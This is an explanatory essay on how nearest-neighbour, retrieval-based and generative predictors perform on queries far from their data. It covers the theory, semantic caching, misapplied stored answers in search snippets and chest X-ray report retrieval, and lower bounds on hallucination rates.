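# Reliability of nearest-neighbour and retrieval-based predictors far from their training data

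## How lookup, retrieval and generation produce an answer

A nearest-neighbour predictor answers a new question by finding the most similar questions in a collection of past ones and reusing their answers. An estate agent does much the same when pricing a flat from recent sales of comparable flats. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to the *Book of Optics*, where the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Alhazen made an exception for objects too different from everything seen before. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges formalised the method in 1951, and in 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a theorem that established its credibility.

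Language models have made the older method of lookup newly appealing, because some of the fluent text they generate is false. A system that can return only stored answers seems to avoid this problem, except when a question is about something outside its stored data.

A *lookup predictor* is any system that answers a new input, the *query*, by finding and using the most similar past examples. Its *store* is the collection of past inputs with their answers.

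### From exact matches to near ones

The simplest lookup is a table. If the store holds the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and the query is $x$, the table returns

$$f(x) = y_i \ \text{ if } x = x_i \text{ for some } i, \quad \text{and no answer otherwise.}$$

*Top 10 Algorithms in Data Mining* (Wu et al., 2008) calls exact-match lookup the Rote classifier and notes that it fails on many queries because they match no stored example exactly. This weakness is severe with free text. In a test reported in *SemanticALLI* (2026), a paper on reusing earlier outputs in AI agents, none of 500 prompts had an exact match.

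Nearest-neighbour methods replace "equal" with "close". They need a distance function $\rho(x, x')$ that gives a number for how far apart two inputs are. Sort the store by distance from the query, and write $x_{(1)}$ for the closest input, $x_{(2)}$ for the next, and $y_{(1)}, y_{(2)}$ for their answers. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) copies the first:

$$f_{\text{1-NN}}(x) = y_{(1)}.$$

One neighbour may be a freak or a recording error, so *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) prediction consults several. When the answers are categories, the $k$ neighbours vote, and when the answers are numbers, the rule averages them:

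$$f_{\text{vote}}(x) = \arg\max_v \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_{(i)} = v], \qquad f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, so the left-hand formula picks the answer $v$ with the most votes. A larger $k$ smooths out noise in individual answers but includes more distant neighbours, whose answers may have little to do with the query. As Chen and Shah note, setting $k = n$ gives every query the same prediction, the average of all the stored answers.

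A refinement gives closer neighbours more say. Wu and colleagues describe the common choice of weight, one over the squared distance, for voting; the same weights work for an average:

$$f_{\text{weighted}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, y_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\rho(x, x_{(i)})^2}.$$

Suppose the three flats most like yours sold for £200,000, £210,000 and £250,000, and lie at distances 1, 2 and 5. The plain average is £220,000. Weighting each price by the inverse square of its distance gives weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and an average of about £203,500. If all three distances were a hundred times larger, none of these flats would resemble yours, but the prediction would be the same, because every weight would shrink by the same factor and that factor cancels in the average. The weights depend only on how the neighbours' distances compare with one another, so they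 don't show whether any neighbour is close.

Fixed-radius prediction, a variant of nearest-neighbour prediction, averages only the examples within a set distance $h$ of the query. If there are none, someone has to decide what the system should do (the textbook formula in Chen and Shah returns zero). Plain k-NN doesn't require that decision, since every query has $k$ nearest neighbours, however remote they are.

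### What counts as close

All of this assumes that a distance function has already been chosen, and that choice largely determines the answer. Wu and colleagues give the example of people described by height (1.5 to 1.8 metres), weight (90 to 300 pounds) and income ($10,000 to $1,000,000). If the ordinary straight-line distance is computed from the raw numbers, income swamps the other two. Someone of your height and weight who earns $5,000 more than you counts as farther away than someone 200 pounds heavier who earns $1,000 more. Rescaling the three measurements fixes this, but any rescaling involves deciding how much each measurement should matter.

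Text and images have no natural columns to rescale. The usual approach is to compute an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places the input in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. A neural network normally does the computing, after training on examples of what belongs together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) sets out the standard matching rule: with $e(\cdot)$ for the embedding, accept a stored item $c$ as a match for the query $q$ when

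$$\cos\big(e(q), e(c)\big) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer picks.

This rule is in everyday commercial use. A *semantic cache* is a 1-NN predictor with a threshold that sits in front of a language model. When a new question is close enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer, which saves the cost of generating a new one. In the *SemanticALLI* test, exact matching found no stored matches, but semantic matching with a threshold of 0.90 found one for 38.7% of the prompts.

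A high similarity score does not guarantee that the stored answer fits the new question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) points out that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" can score as highly similar, though they need different answers. Negation causes the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grant funding with two altered copies. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the contradiction scores as the closer match. This example covers one sentence and one embedding model, but swapped roles (who did what to whom) and misplaced modifiers cause similar errors. In all these cases most of the words stay the same, and the embedding mostly reflects the words.

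Raising the threshold reduces errors but also makes the cache less useful. On pairs of similar questions from Quora, *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that about 10% of the cached answers did not fit the new question at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.97 this fell to 3%, but the cache caught only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. With a strict enough threshold, the nearest-neighbour rule matches only identical questions, just like an exact lookup table. In some settings, no threshold works. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a trial on synthetic prompts that looked alike but never repeated, so no old answer was ever correct. The exact cache returned nothing, while the semantic cache returned only wrong answers.

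An embedding's measure of similarity depends on what its training rewarded. Chen and Shah show that random forests and boosted decision trees, which are rarely thought of as lookups, are weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn their own distance.

### Four designs, from stored to composed

Systems that answer questions differ in how much of the output they take from a store and how much they compose. Four designs cover most of the range: the exact table, k-NN, a generative model that reads retrieved text, and a generative model alone. (A *generative model* composes its output from learned parameters and does not have to return anything stored.)

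The same question can go through all four. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for test questions that merely reword a training question. In one pair they found, the training question is "when are the oscar nominations for 2018 announced", with the answer January 23 2018, and the test question is "when will the 2018 oscar nominations be announced". In this example, the training set is the store and the test question is the query.

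The exact table finds no identical string and gives no answer. It would give no answer to the other test questions either, because the three datasets in the study contain no exact duplicates. However, for between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions, the training set contains a reworded version with the same answer.

A 1-NN predictor with a reasonable embedding finds the twin and returns "January 23 2018", which is correct. The system computes only which entry to return, and copies the output from the store. A vote among several neighbours also only selects a stored answer. Averaging is a partial exception because it can produce a number that no stored example contains, such as the £220,000 flat price in the earlier example.

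Next comes *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a generative model receives retrieved documents and then writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and computed an embedding for each. For a query $x$, the system embeds the query too, and gives each passage $z$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$ that rises with the inner product of the two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up). It keeps the top few passages, joins each to the question, and passes the result to a language model with 400 million parameters, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$:

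$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor is a nearest-neighbour search. The second generates the answer one word-piece at a time and can assign probability to strings that appear in no passage. For the Oscars query, the search should retrieve passages on the 2018 ceremony, and the model then writes a date, probably the one given in those passages.

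A model that retrieves text may also use knowledge stored in its parameters. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system of Lewis, Perez and colleagues still got 11.8% of such questions right on one benchmark, where a system that only copies spans of text would have scored zero. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes a way to tell the two sources apart, which is to put a false answer in the retrieved text and see whether the model repeats it. The model studied there sometimes copied from the text and sometimes answered from its parameters with high confidence.

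The generative model alone has only its parameters. If asked about the 2018 nominations, it may well produce the right date, but it consults no record and so cannot show a stored entry that supports its answer. A lookup can always show the neighbours it used, which Chen and Shah count among the main reasons for the method's popularity.

Changing one digit gives a question about the 2019 nominations, which came out on 22 January 2019. If the store has no entry for that year, the exact table again returns nothing. The 1-NN predictor very likely finds the 2018 question, because the wording is almost identical, and returns January 23 2018, which is correct only for 2018. The RAG system should answer correctly if its passages cover the 2019 ceremony; if they do not, it may copy the 2018 date or write a different one. The model on its own will either recall the date or produce something that looks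 like one.

The boundaries between these designs are blurry, and current work is shifting them. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains an add-on memory to reproduce the predictions a language model would make if it were given the retrieved evidence. The resulting system retrieves nothing when it answers, so it belongs with the generative models, even though its training relied on retrieval.

### Where the guarantee holds

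The estate agent's files hold ten years of sales of flats in one town, all between 30 and 120 square metres. The *support* is the region of input space in which stored examples can occur, here roughly flats of that size in that town. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every ball around the point, however small, has a positive probability of containing a new example. A *far query*, such as a request to value a lighthouse, lies outside the support or in a part of it where stored examples are sparse.

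The world can also change while the stored files stay the same. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $X$ changes, but the distribution of the correct answer $Y$ given $X$ does not. For example, most sellers one year might have large flats, but each flat still sells for what it would have sold for before. Under *concept shift*, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes, as when a railway station opens and the same flat that sold for £200,000 is now worth £240,000.

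The classical guarantee for nearest neighbours assumes that neither has happened. Take a yes-or-no question, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the correct answer is "yes" for input $x$. Some error is unavoidable when $\eta(x)$ is not 0 or 1. The best possible rule picks the likelier answer and errs with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$; call its average error $R^*$. With unlimited data the nearest neighbour sits practically on top of the query, so its answer behaves like a second toss of the same biased coin. Two tosses disagree with probability $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$. If $\eta(x) = 0.9$, the best rule errs 10% of the time and copying the neighbour errs 18% of the time. Averaging over all queries gives the result of Cover and Hart:

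$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \text{error}_{\text{1-NN}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))\big] \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*) \;\le\; 2R^*.$$

Lookup using only the single nearest neighbour therefore makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule. Cover and Hart's proof required some conditions on the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave a short proof that doesn't need them when the inputs are lists of numbers. If $k$ grows with the store, but more slowly than the store, the error falls to that of the best rule, $R^*$.

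Devroye's proof also shows where the guarantee stops. As examples are added to the store, the nearest neighbour closes in on the query only if the query lies in the support of the distribution they come from. A query drawn from that same distribution lies there with probability one. The theorem gives no guarantee for a query outside the support, because there is some ball around it into which stored examples never fall. For example, adding another million flats to the agent's files would not produce a close match for a lighthouse.

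Even without any shift, the nearest neighbour may be very far from the query because real stores are finite, particularly when each input consists of many numbers (Georgia Tech lecture notes, 2020). Chen and Shah illustrate this with a bell curve, where most stored examples cluster around the middle. The neighbours of a query in the tail come from that cluster, so the prediction is poor unless the true answer barely changes between them and the query.

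Three questions remain about lookup predictors far from their data. Can a lookup fabricate, meaning output a claim that neither its store nor the query supports? What does it predict for a far query, given that it always has a nearest neighbour? Is that prediction more reliable than a generative model's answer to the same query?

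## Can a lookup make things up?

The argument that a lookup cannot make things up is short. $T(y, x)$ means "answer $y$ is true of input $x$", and $f(x)$ is the output on query $x$, as before.

1. Every output is a stored item: $f(x) = y_i$ for some $i$.
2. Every stored item is true of its own example: $T(y_i, x_i)$ for every $i$.
3. An item that is true of its own example is also true of the query: if $T(y_i, x_i)$, then $T(y_i, x)$.

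So $T(f(x), x)$ always holds, and no output is false.

The argument is valid, so whenever a lookup returns something false, at least one premise has failed. People who build such systems rely on the argument, usually without stating it. *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Jeong, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that answers a chest X-ray with stored radiology reports. It lists as the method's biggest advantage that "the clinical coherency of human-written reports is guaranteed". Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, says that the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because they show only what top web results support. A language model writes those summaries from web pages, so they are closer to RAG than to pure lookup, but the reasoning is the same.

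Premise 1 rules out fabrication, premise 2 rules out repeating an error that was already in the store, and premise 3 rules out a *misapplied answer*, which was true of its own example but is false of the query. For example, the 2018 date is a misapplied answer if it is returned for a question about the 2019 Oscar nominations.

Whichever of the three premises fails, the person reading the output sees the same kind of confident false statement. Premises 1 and 2 describe the system and its store, so an engineer can check them before any query arrives. Only premise 3 can fail because a query is far away, since it alone concerns how the query relates to the stored example. If the estate agent's 1-NN predictor is asked to value a lighthouse, it will return the correctly recorded price of a real flat, which is not a fabrication.

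### Copying pieces instead of whole items

Premise 1 holds for 1-NN and for voting, but not for averaging. This hardly matters when predicting the price of a flat, because a price between two real prices is a sensible guess. It matters a lot for other answers, such as the date of an event. If someone asks when the French monarchy fell, and the two nearest stored answers are 1792 and 1848, the average is 1820, which is wrong because France had a king throughout that year.

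A lookup can also make things up in a less obvious way, by combining sentences it has copied. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied extractive summaries, which consist entirely of sentences or fragments copied from the original article. Four annotators checked 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles, and found at least one of five types of problem in 484 of them (30.3%).

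One of the articles, about rubbish on Mount Everest, reports that most climbers who try for the summit fail, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, and "That's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. One system copied only the first and third statements, so in its summary the army seems to be going because the climbers failed. Another system put the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seem to have died for the cleanup, when according to the article they died attempting to reach the peak. Every word in both summaries comes from the article, in the original order, but each summary makes a claim that isn't in the article.

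The 30.3% overstates how often this happens, because only two of the five problems produce a claim that the article doesn't support. Words like "that" or "they" pointed to the wrong thing in 63 summaries (3.9%), and a false connection between statements appeared in 18 (1.1%), so at most about 5% contained a fabrication in the strict sense. The other three problems are milder. A pronoun or similar phrase had lost its referent in 15.4% of summaries, half of a contrast or explanation was missing in 10.7%, and 4.9% were misleading because of what was selected, such as one that implied some football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

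Zhang and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies of summaries that systems had written in new words. One of those studies found that the original article did not support about 30% of the summaries, and another judged about 42% unfaithful. The 30% is the best comparison for the 5%, since both count unsupported claims, and on this evidence copying reduces fabrication. The rewriting systems date from 2021 or earlier, though, and current ones may well do better. Copying helps because a common error in rewritten summaries is a wrong name or a wrong action, which can't happen inside a copied sentence. The errors in extractive summaries all come from how the copied sentences are joined.

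More joins therefore mean more risk. The safest of the 16 systems just copied the first three sentences of the article. The two worst picked the sentences or fragments that overlapped most with a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article, and the one that picked fragments produced the most false connections. Some language models with retrieval splice text together word by word, which removes almost all of the guarantee. The 16 systems at least drew each summary from one article about one subject, whereas a lookup that takes its sentences from different documents can't count on them sharing a subject.

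Checking for contradictions does not solve the problem. Jeong and colleagues' system, X-REM, can join two stored reports, and it uses a language model to reject a second report that repeats or contradicts the first. Removing this filter left the estimated error score almost unchanged (3.790 against 3.781, where lower is better). The filter could not have caught the Everest errors, because two true statements that suggest a false connection don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also tried five standard automatic measures of summary quality, some of which count copied text as faithful by definition. Four of the five had little or no correlation with the annotators' judgements. A detector they built for the purpose did better. It was right 28 of the 32 times it flagged a misdirected pronoun or phrase, but it missed more than half of the 60 cases the annotators had marked.

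### When the store is wrong

Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt, since no large collection is free of mistakes. In May 2024 someone asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" and got a serious answer in an AI summary. Google later explained that hardly anyone had asked this before and that hardly any web pages addressed it. The summary "faithfully linked" to one that did, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Other summaries drew on forum jokes, including the advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

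A query's distance from the stored items affects which item is returned, though not whether the items are true. A common question has thousands of sensible pages close to it, so a single joke is unlikely to be the best match. But if no serious author has written about the question, the joke may be the only page nearby. Errors therefore do more harm where the store is sparse, even if they are no more common there.

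Search engines can reduce repeated errors by cross-checking. A 2022 post by Google describes this for *featured snippets*, the boxes that quote a passage from one web page above the other search results. A snippet is close to a 1-NN answer, with the web as its store. When the snippet highlights a short answer, such as 8⅓ minutes for sunlight to reach the Earth, the system checks whether other high-quality pages agree, even if they word it differently. Like raising $k$, this protects against one bad page if there are other good pages to compare it with.

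Expert-written stores have errors too. *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, a review by Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024), cites a discrepancy rate of 3–5% in radiologists' reports. A blinded test by Jeong and colleagues found errors far more often. They showed radiologists an X-ray image with a report, without saying where the report came from, and asked them to grade its errors. When the report was the original one written by a radiologist for that image, the graders found it free of errors in only 34% of 53 ratings. In 49% they found nothing worse than an error too minor to act on, and in 6% they found an error of the most serious grade, an emergency. Some of these "errors" are probably differences in information, because each grader saw a single image, while the original radiologist may have had other views and the patient's history. Still, premise 2 requires every stored item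 to be true, and even a hospital archive falls well short of that.

### True answers to other questions

If the query is identical to a stored input, premise 3 holds automatically, as long as the input includes everything the answer depends on. An exact table is so safe because it answers only when there is an identical match. Once the system accepts near matches, premise 3 is no longer guaranteed, because it holds only if the differences between the query and the stored example don't matter.

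Some questions rest on a false premise, so no store contains a correct answer to them. In 2022 people noticed that Google had an answer to "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" *'Data Void'* (Hern, 2022) gives the featured snippet's reply as "1865", the year Lincoln was assassinated. Google described the snippet as showing accurate information about Lincoln's death. The stored information was correct and the system invented nothing; the claim about Snoopy came from the question. Any date would be a false answer to that question, so a larger or more accurate store would not help. Cross-checking sources for agreement doesn't help either, since all good sources agree on 1865. The system has to reject the question or decline to answer. Google trained its systems to detect such false premises and reported that snippets now appeared 40% less often in these cases, so most of them still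 appeared.

Google called false-premise questions "not very common". Estimates from forums and chatbots are higher, though people may ask questions differently there than in a search box. *CREPE* (2022) found false assumptions in 25% of the questions it collected from online forums. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false assumptions in about 13%.

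Detecting these questions is harder than it sounds, because a system that is good at rejecting false assumptions tends to reject true ones too. Wang and colleagues tested language models, but a lookup with a false-premise filter in front of it would face the same trade-off. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on questions with false premises ($V_F$) and on ordinary questions ($V_T$), and weighted the scores by how common each kind is:

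$$\text{expected score} = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

By this measure, the best method was to answer the question directly without looking for false premises. The weak point was the fact-checking. In one of the best results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 94% of false assumptions in a set of simple factual questions, but accepted only 76% of the true ones. If 13% of questions have a false premise, each question contains one assumption, and these rates carry over, a filter using these checks would correctly flag about 12% of all questions and wrongly flag about 21%. Nearly two thirds of the questions it blocked would then have no false premise. Gemini did far worse on assumptions about cancer, accepting no more than a third of the true ones under any setting.

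### Chest X-ray reports copied from other patients

A case from radiology shows how a lookup can produce what looks exactly like a fabrication while copying only what doctors wrote. Endo, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, introduced a system called CXR-RePaiR, which treats report writing as a search. One neural network embeds images and another embeds text, and training teaches them to place an X-ray close to the report that belongs with it. For a new image $x$, the system computes a score for every stored report $r$,

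$$s(r, x) = g(r) \cdot h(x),$$

where $g(r)$ and $h(x)$ are the embeddings of the report and the image, and it returns the report with the highest score. In a second mode it searches single sentences and joins the best few. Endo and colleagues found that it matched or beat earlier report generators on clinical measures, including on X-rays from an outside dataset.

The store is MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 227,835 reports on 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital, or about 3.5 examinations per patient, as Sloan and colleagues note. The radiologists who wrote the reports often had an earlier scan to compare with, and wrote phrases like "unchanged from the prior radiograph". CXR-RePaiR copies these phrases into reports for new patients, even though it receives only the new image and no earlier scan.

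Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, measured how common such phrases are in the store by searching for 18 keywords, including "unchanged", "prior", "stable" and "again". At least one appeared in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. This somewhat overcounts real comparisons, because some matches, such as "degenerative changes in the spine", describe a condition and don't refer to an earlier scan. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) checked a similar keyword method against radiologists on 165 AI-generated reports. The keyword method found 0.76 references per report, and the radiologists found 0.63. Even with a correction of that size, references to earlier scans would be very common in the store.

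Ramesh and colleagues print one example in full. The patient's radiologist had frontal and side views, saw no fluid around the lungs, and described the heart as slightly enlarged and unchanged since the previous scan. CXR-RePaiR's report for the same patient has a severely enlarged heart that "may have progressed", fluid on both sides, and a remark that the amount is impossible to assess from a single frontal view. Presumably each statement was true of the patient it was written for. This patient did have an earlier scan, but the system was not given it, and the suggestion of progression contradicts the radiologist's comparison of the two. For someone having a first X-ray, the same words would refer to a scan that did not exist.

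Ramesh and colleagues call these references hallucinations, and a doctor reading one would probably agree. In the terms used here, they are misapplied answers, at least when the system returns a whole report. Joining sentences from several patients can also produce fabrications of the Everest kind. A closer match would not have prevented the misapplied references, because two patients can have nearly identical lungs even if one has had ten earlier scans and the other none. The embedding measures how well the text fits the picture, but "unchanged" depends on the patient's history, which the picture doesn't show. Premise 3 can therefore fail at a very small distance if the distance leaves out something that the answer mentions.

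Ramesh and colleagues edited the store to remove references to earlier scans. They had 103 reports rewritten without such references and used most of them to train a language model that labels each word KEEP or REMOVE. They then ran this model over the whole collection and retrained the retrieval system on the result. The new version is called CXR-ReDonE. They also tried having GPT-3 rewrite the sentences, but it was less accurate and would have cost an estimated $16,560. The number of keywords in the store fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords are harmless uses of "change".

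To measure the effect on outputs, they trained the same system on the original store and on the edited one, then compared the two versions on 2,192 test images. A radiologist and two medical students had removed or rewritten the references to earlier scans in the correct reports for these images. Higher scores in the table are better.

| What the system returns | Similarity of wording (BERTScore), original → edited | Similarity of findings, original → edited | Overlap of clinical terms (RadGraph F1), original → edited |
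|---|---|---|---|
| One whole report | 0.2083 → 0.2160 | 0.3410 → 0.3601 | 0.0895 → 0.0925 |
| One sentence | 0.2129 → 0.2159 | 0.3880 → 0.3967 | 0.0838 → 0.0864 |
| Two sentences | 0.2292 → 0.2351 | 0.3822 → 0.3859 | 0.1045 → 0.1056 |
| Three sentences | 0.2179 → 0.2254 | 0.3710 → 0.3779 | 0.1083 → 0.1112 |

Every score rose by 1% to 6% of its original value. Part of these small gains may be automatic, because the test reports no longer contained comparisons. Any output without comparisons would therefore resemble them more, even if it described the patient no better. The evidence that the outputs contain fewer references is a handful of examples, since the 68% figure was measured in the store and not in the outputs.

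One of those examples shows that the repair removes only one kind of misapplied answer. With the original store, the system's report included "Cardiomediastinal contours stable", which implies a comparison. The report from the edited store omits that phrase, but it mentions a feeding tube that does not appear in the correct report and puts the tip of a catheter in a different place.

The edit also put new errors into the store, so in fixing a failure of premise 3 it damaged premise 2. The program could only delete words, and it left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", with no verb. A worse error was in a report on a patient who had been treated for cancer. The radiologist had written that the finding might be an after-effect of radiation, but that a recurrence could not be excluded. The edit removed the harmless explanation and kept the warning about malignancy.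 A lookup can now return that sentence to anyone, although no radiologist wrote it.

Generative models trained on reports like these also refer to earlier scans they were never given, so lookup is no worse in this respect. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write reports from images alone. Words of comparison appeared in 22.9% of its detailed findings and 43.8% of its concluding impressions. They then trained a version with the patients' real histories, including any earlier scans, and left the comparison phrases in the training reports. When they tested this version without any history, the figures fell to 10.7% and 25.8%. These are also keyword counts and are probably too high, but the fall suggests that the model had partly learned when such phrases are appropriate.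 A lookup could similarly include the history in its query, so that first-time patients match only reports on other first-time patients. This would not be enough for patients with earlier scans, because "unchanged" in a retrieved report would still describe a different patient.

References to earlier scans are only one part of the problem. In a blinded test by Jeong and colleagues, graders found no errors in 34% of the reports that radiologists had written for the image in question, compared with 18% for X-REM and 9% for CXR-RePaiR. All of this text comes from human radiologists in the same collection, so the quality of the writing can't explain the gap. Most of the gap must come from giving patients other people's reports, and some from joining reports together. The samples are small (69 ratings for CXR-RePaiR and 118 for X-REM), but X-REM seems to find better matches in the same store because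 it judges the image and text together and doesn't rely only on comparing two separate embeddings. Jeong and colleagues argue that the collection usually holds a much better report than the one earlier systems picked. If so, many misapplied answers here are search failures and have little to do with patients being unlike anyone in the store.

### What tracing an answer to its source can settle

The best argument for lookup is that people can check its answers. When the answer is a whole stored item, anyone with access to the store can find and read the original. A generative model working alone gives readers no such original, and any source it names may not exist or may not contain the claim.

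How much this helps depends on which premise is in doubt. It settles premise 1, because the text is either in the store or it isn't. It helps with premise 2 if the reader can judge the source. Anyone who followed the link about eating rocks had a good chance of noticing that the page was a joke. For premise 3, the reader has to see the stored example as well as the stored answer. A customer who asks how to cancel a subscription and gets instructions for pausing it will spot the mistake if the system also displays the question it matched. Someone who follows the Snoopy snippet to its source will read that John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln.

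In the X-ray case, tracing achieves much less. It would lead a doctor to another patient's report and confirm that a radiologist wrote it and that the system copied it correctly. It would not show whether the report fits the new patient. To find that out, the doctor would have to read the new X-ray, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

Developers can also check a store in advance, because it is finite. Google responded to the rocks episode partly by limiting the use of satire and user-generated posts in its summaries. If a lookup returns only whole items, removing an item guarantees that nobody will receive it again. However, queries that would have matched it now return the next closest item, which may also be unsuitable.

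## What a lookup gives up by refusing to guess

An exact lookup table whose stored answers are all correct never outputs anything false, because it gives an answer only when the query matches a stored input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use such a table to argue against the popular claim that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample, which is easy to build, combines a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, with a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3+8. It outputs "I don't know" for every other question, so it never hallucinates.

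A lookup table that refuses to guess is truthful but not much use, since a system that replied "I don't know" to everything would be just as truthful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that the substantive question is how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. A system's *coverage* is the share of queries it answers rather than declines. How much a table gives up depends on its coverage and on how often a guess would have been right on the queries it declined. The best estimate of a table's coverage comes from a theorem about why language models make errors.

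### Why a model fitted to text makes errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for *base models*, which are language models that have been trained to fit the distribution of a huge body of text but not yet trained further to be helpful or honest. Even at this stage, a model can avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from an error-free training set. But both kinds of model fit the distribution poorly, since it includes many true sentences missing from the training set. A model that fits well has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen, and some of those will be false.

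To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a text with judging one. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains no errors, and the model's own distribution is $\hat p$, so its error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$. Now set a test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from $p$, half are random errors, and the task is to say which is which. Any language model can serve as the judge if we read its probabilities as verdicts: "valid" when $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

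$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each adds about twice its share of the test to the rate at which the model generates errors. If the judge accepts a false text, that text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts, their share of the training distribution is twice their share of the test. A calibrated model puts about as much probability on texts below the threshold as the training distribution does. The valid texts there account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, since each gets no more than $1/|E|$, so the rest is on errors.

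Calibration is measured by $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. This is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in $T$ and the share of the training data that does. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains as often as the forecasts imply. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of all texts in $T$ by the same factor would improve the fit. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

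Further training can therefore remove errors, but makes the model less well calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

### From one-off facts to an error rate

Birthdays are a good test case because no pattern predicts them. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the judge has no way to tell the right date from a wrong one. Since nothing in the training data depends on the missing date, the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training. The judge is then wrong half the time on average, and the factor of 2 cancels that half, so the model's error rate is roughly the share of queries whose answers are missing from the training data.

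Nobody can observe that share directly, but the *singleton rate* estimates it. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, leave out the database and calculator but keep the theorem with the same bound. With at least 99% probability,

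$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Take a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration ($\delta = 0$), 364 wrong dates for each birthday and $N = 10^8$ training examples. The second term is $2/364$, or 0.5%. The third is $(35 + 110.5)/10{,}000$, or 1.5%. So the model must get at least 18.0% of its answers wrong. With less data, the third term takes over:

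| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (the formula gives −70.8%) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. This is a limitation of the proof, so it gives no reason to expect models trained on less data to make fewer errors.

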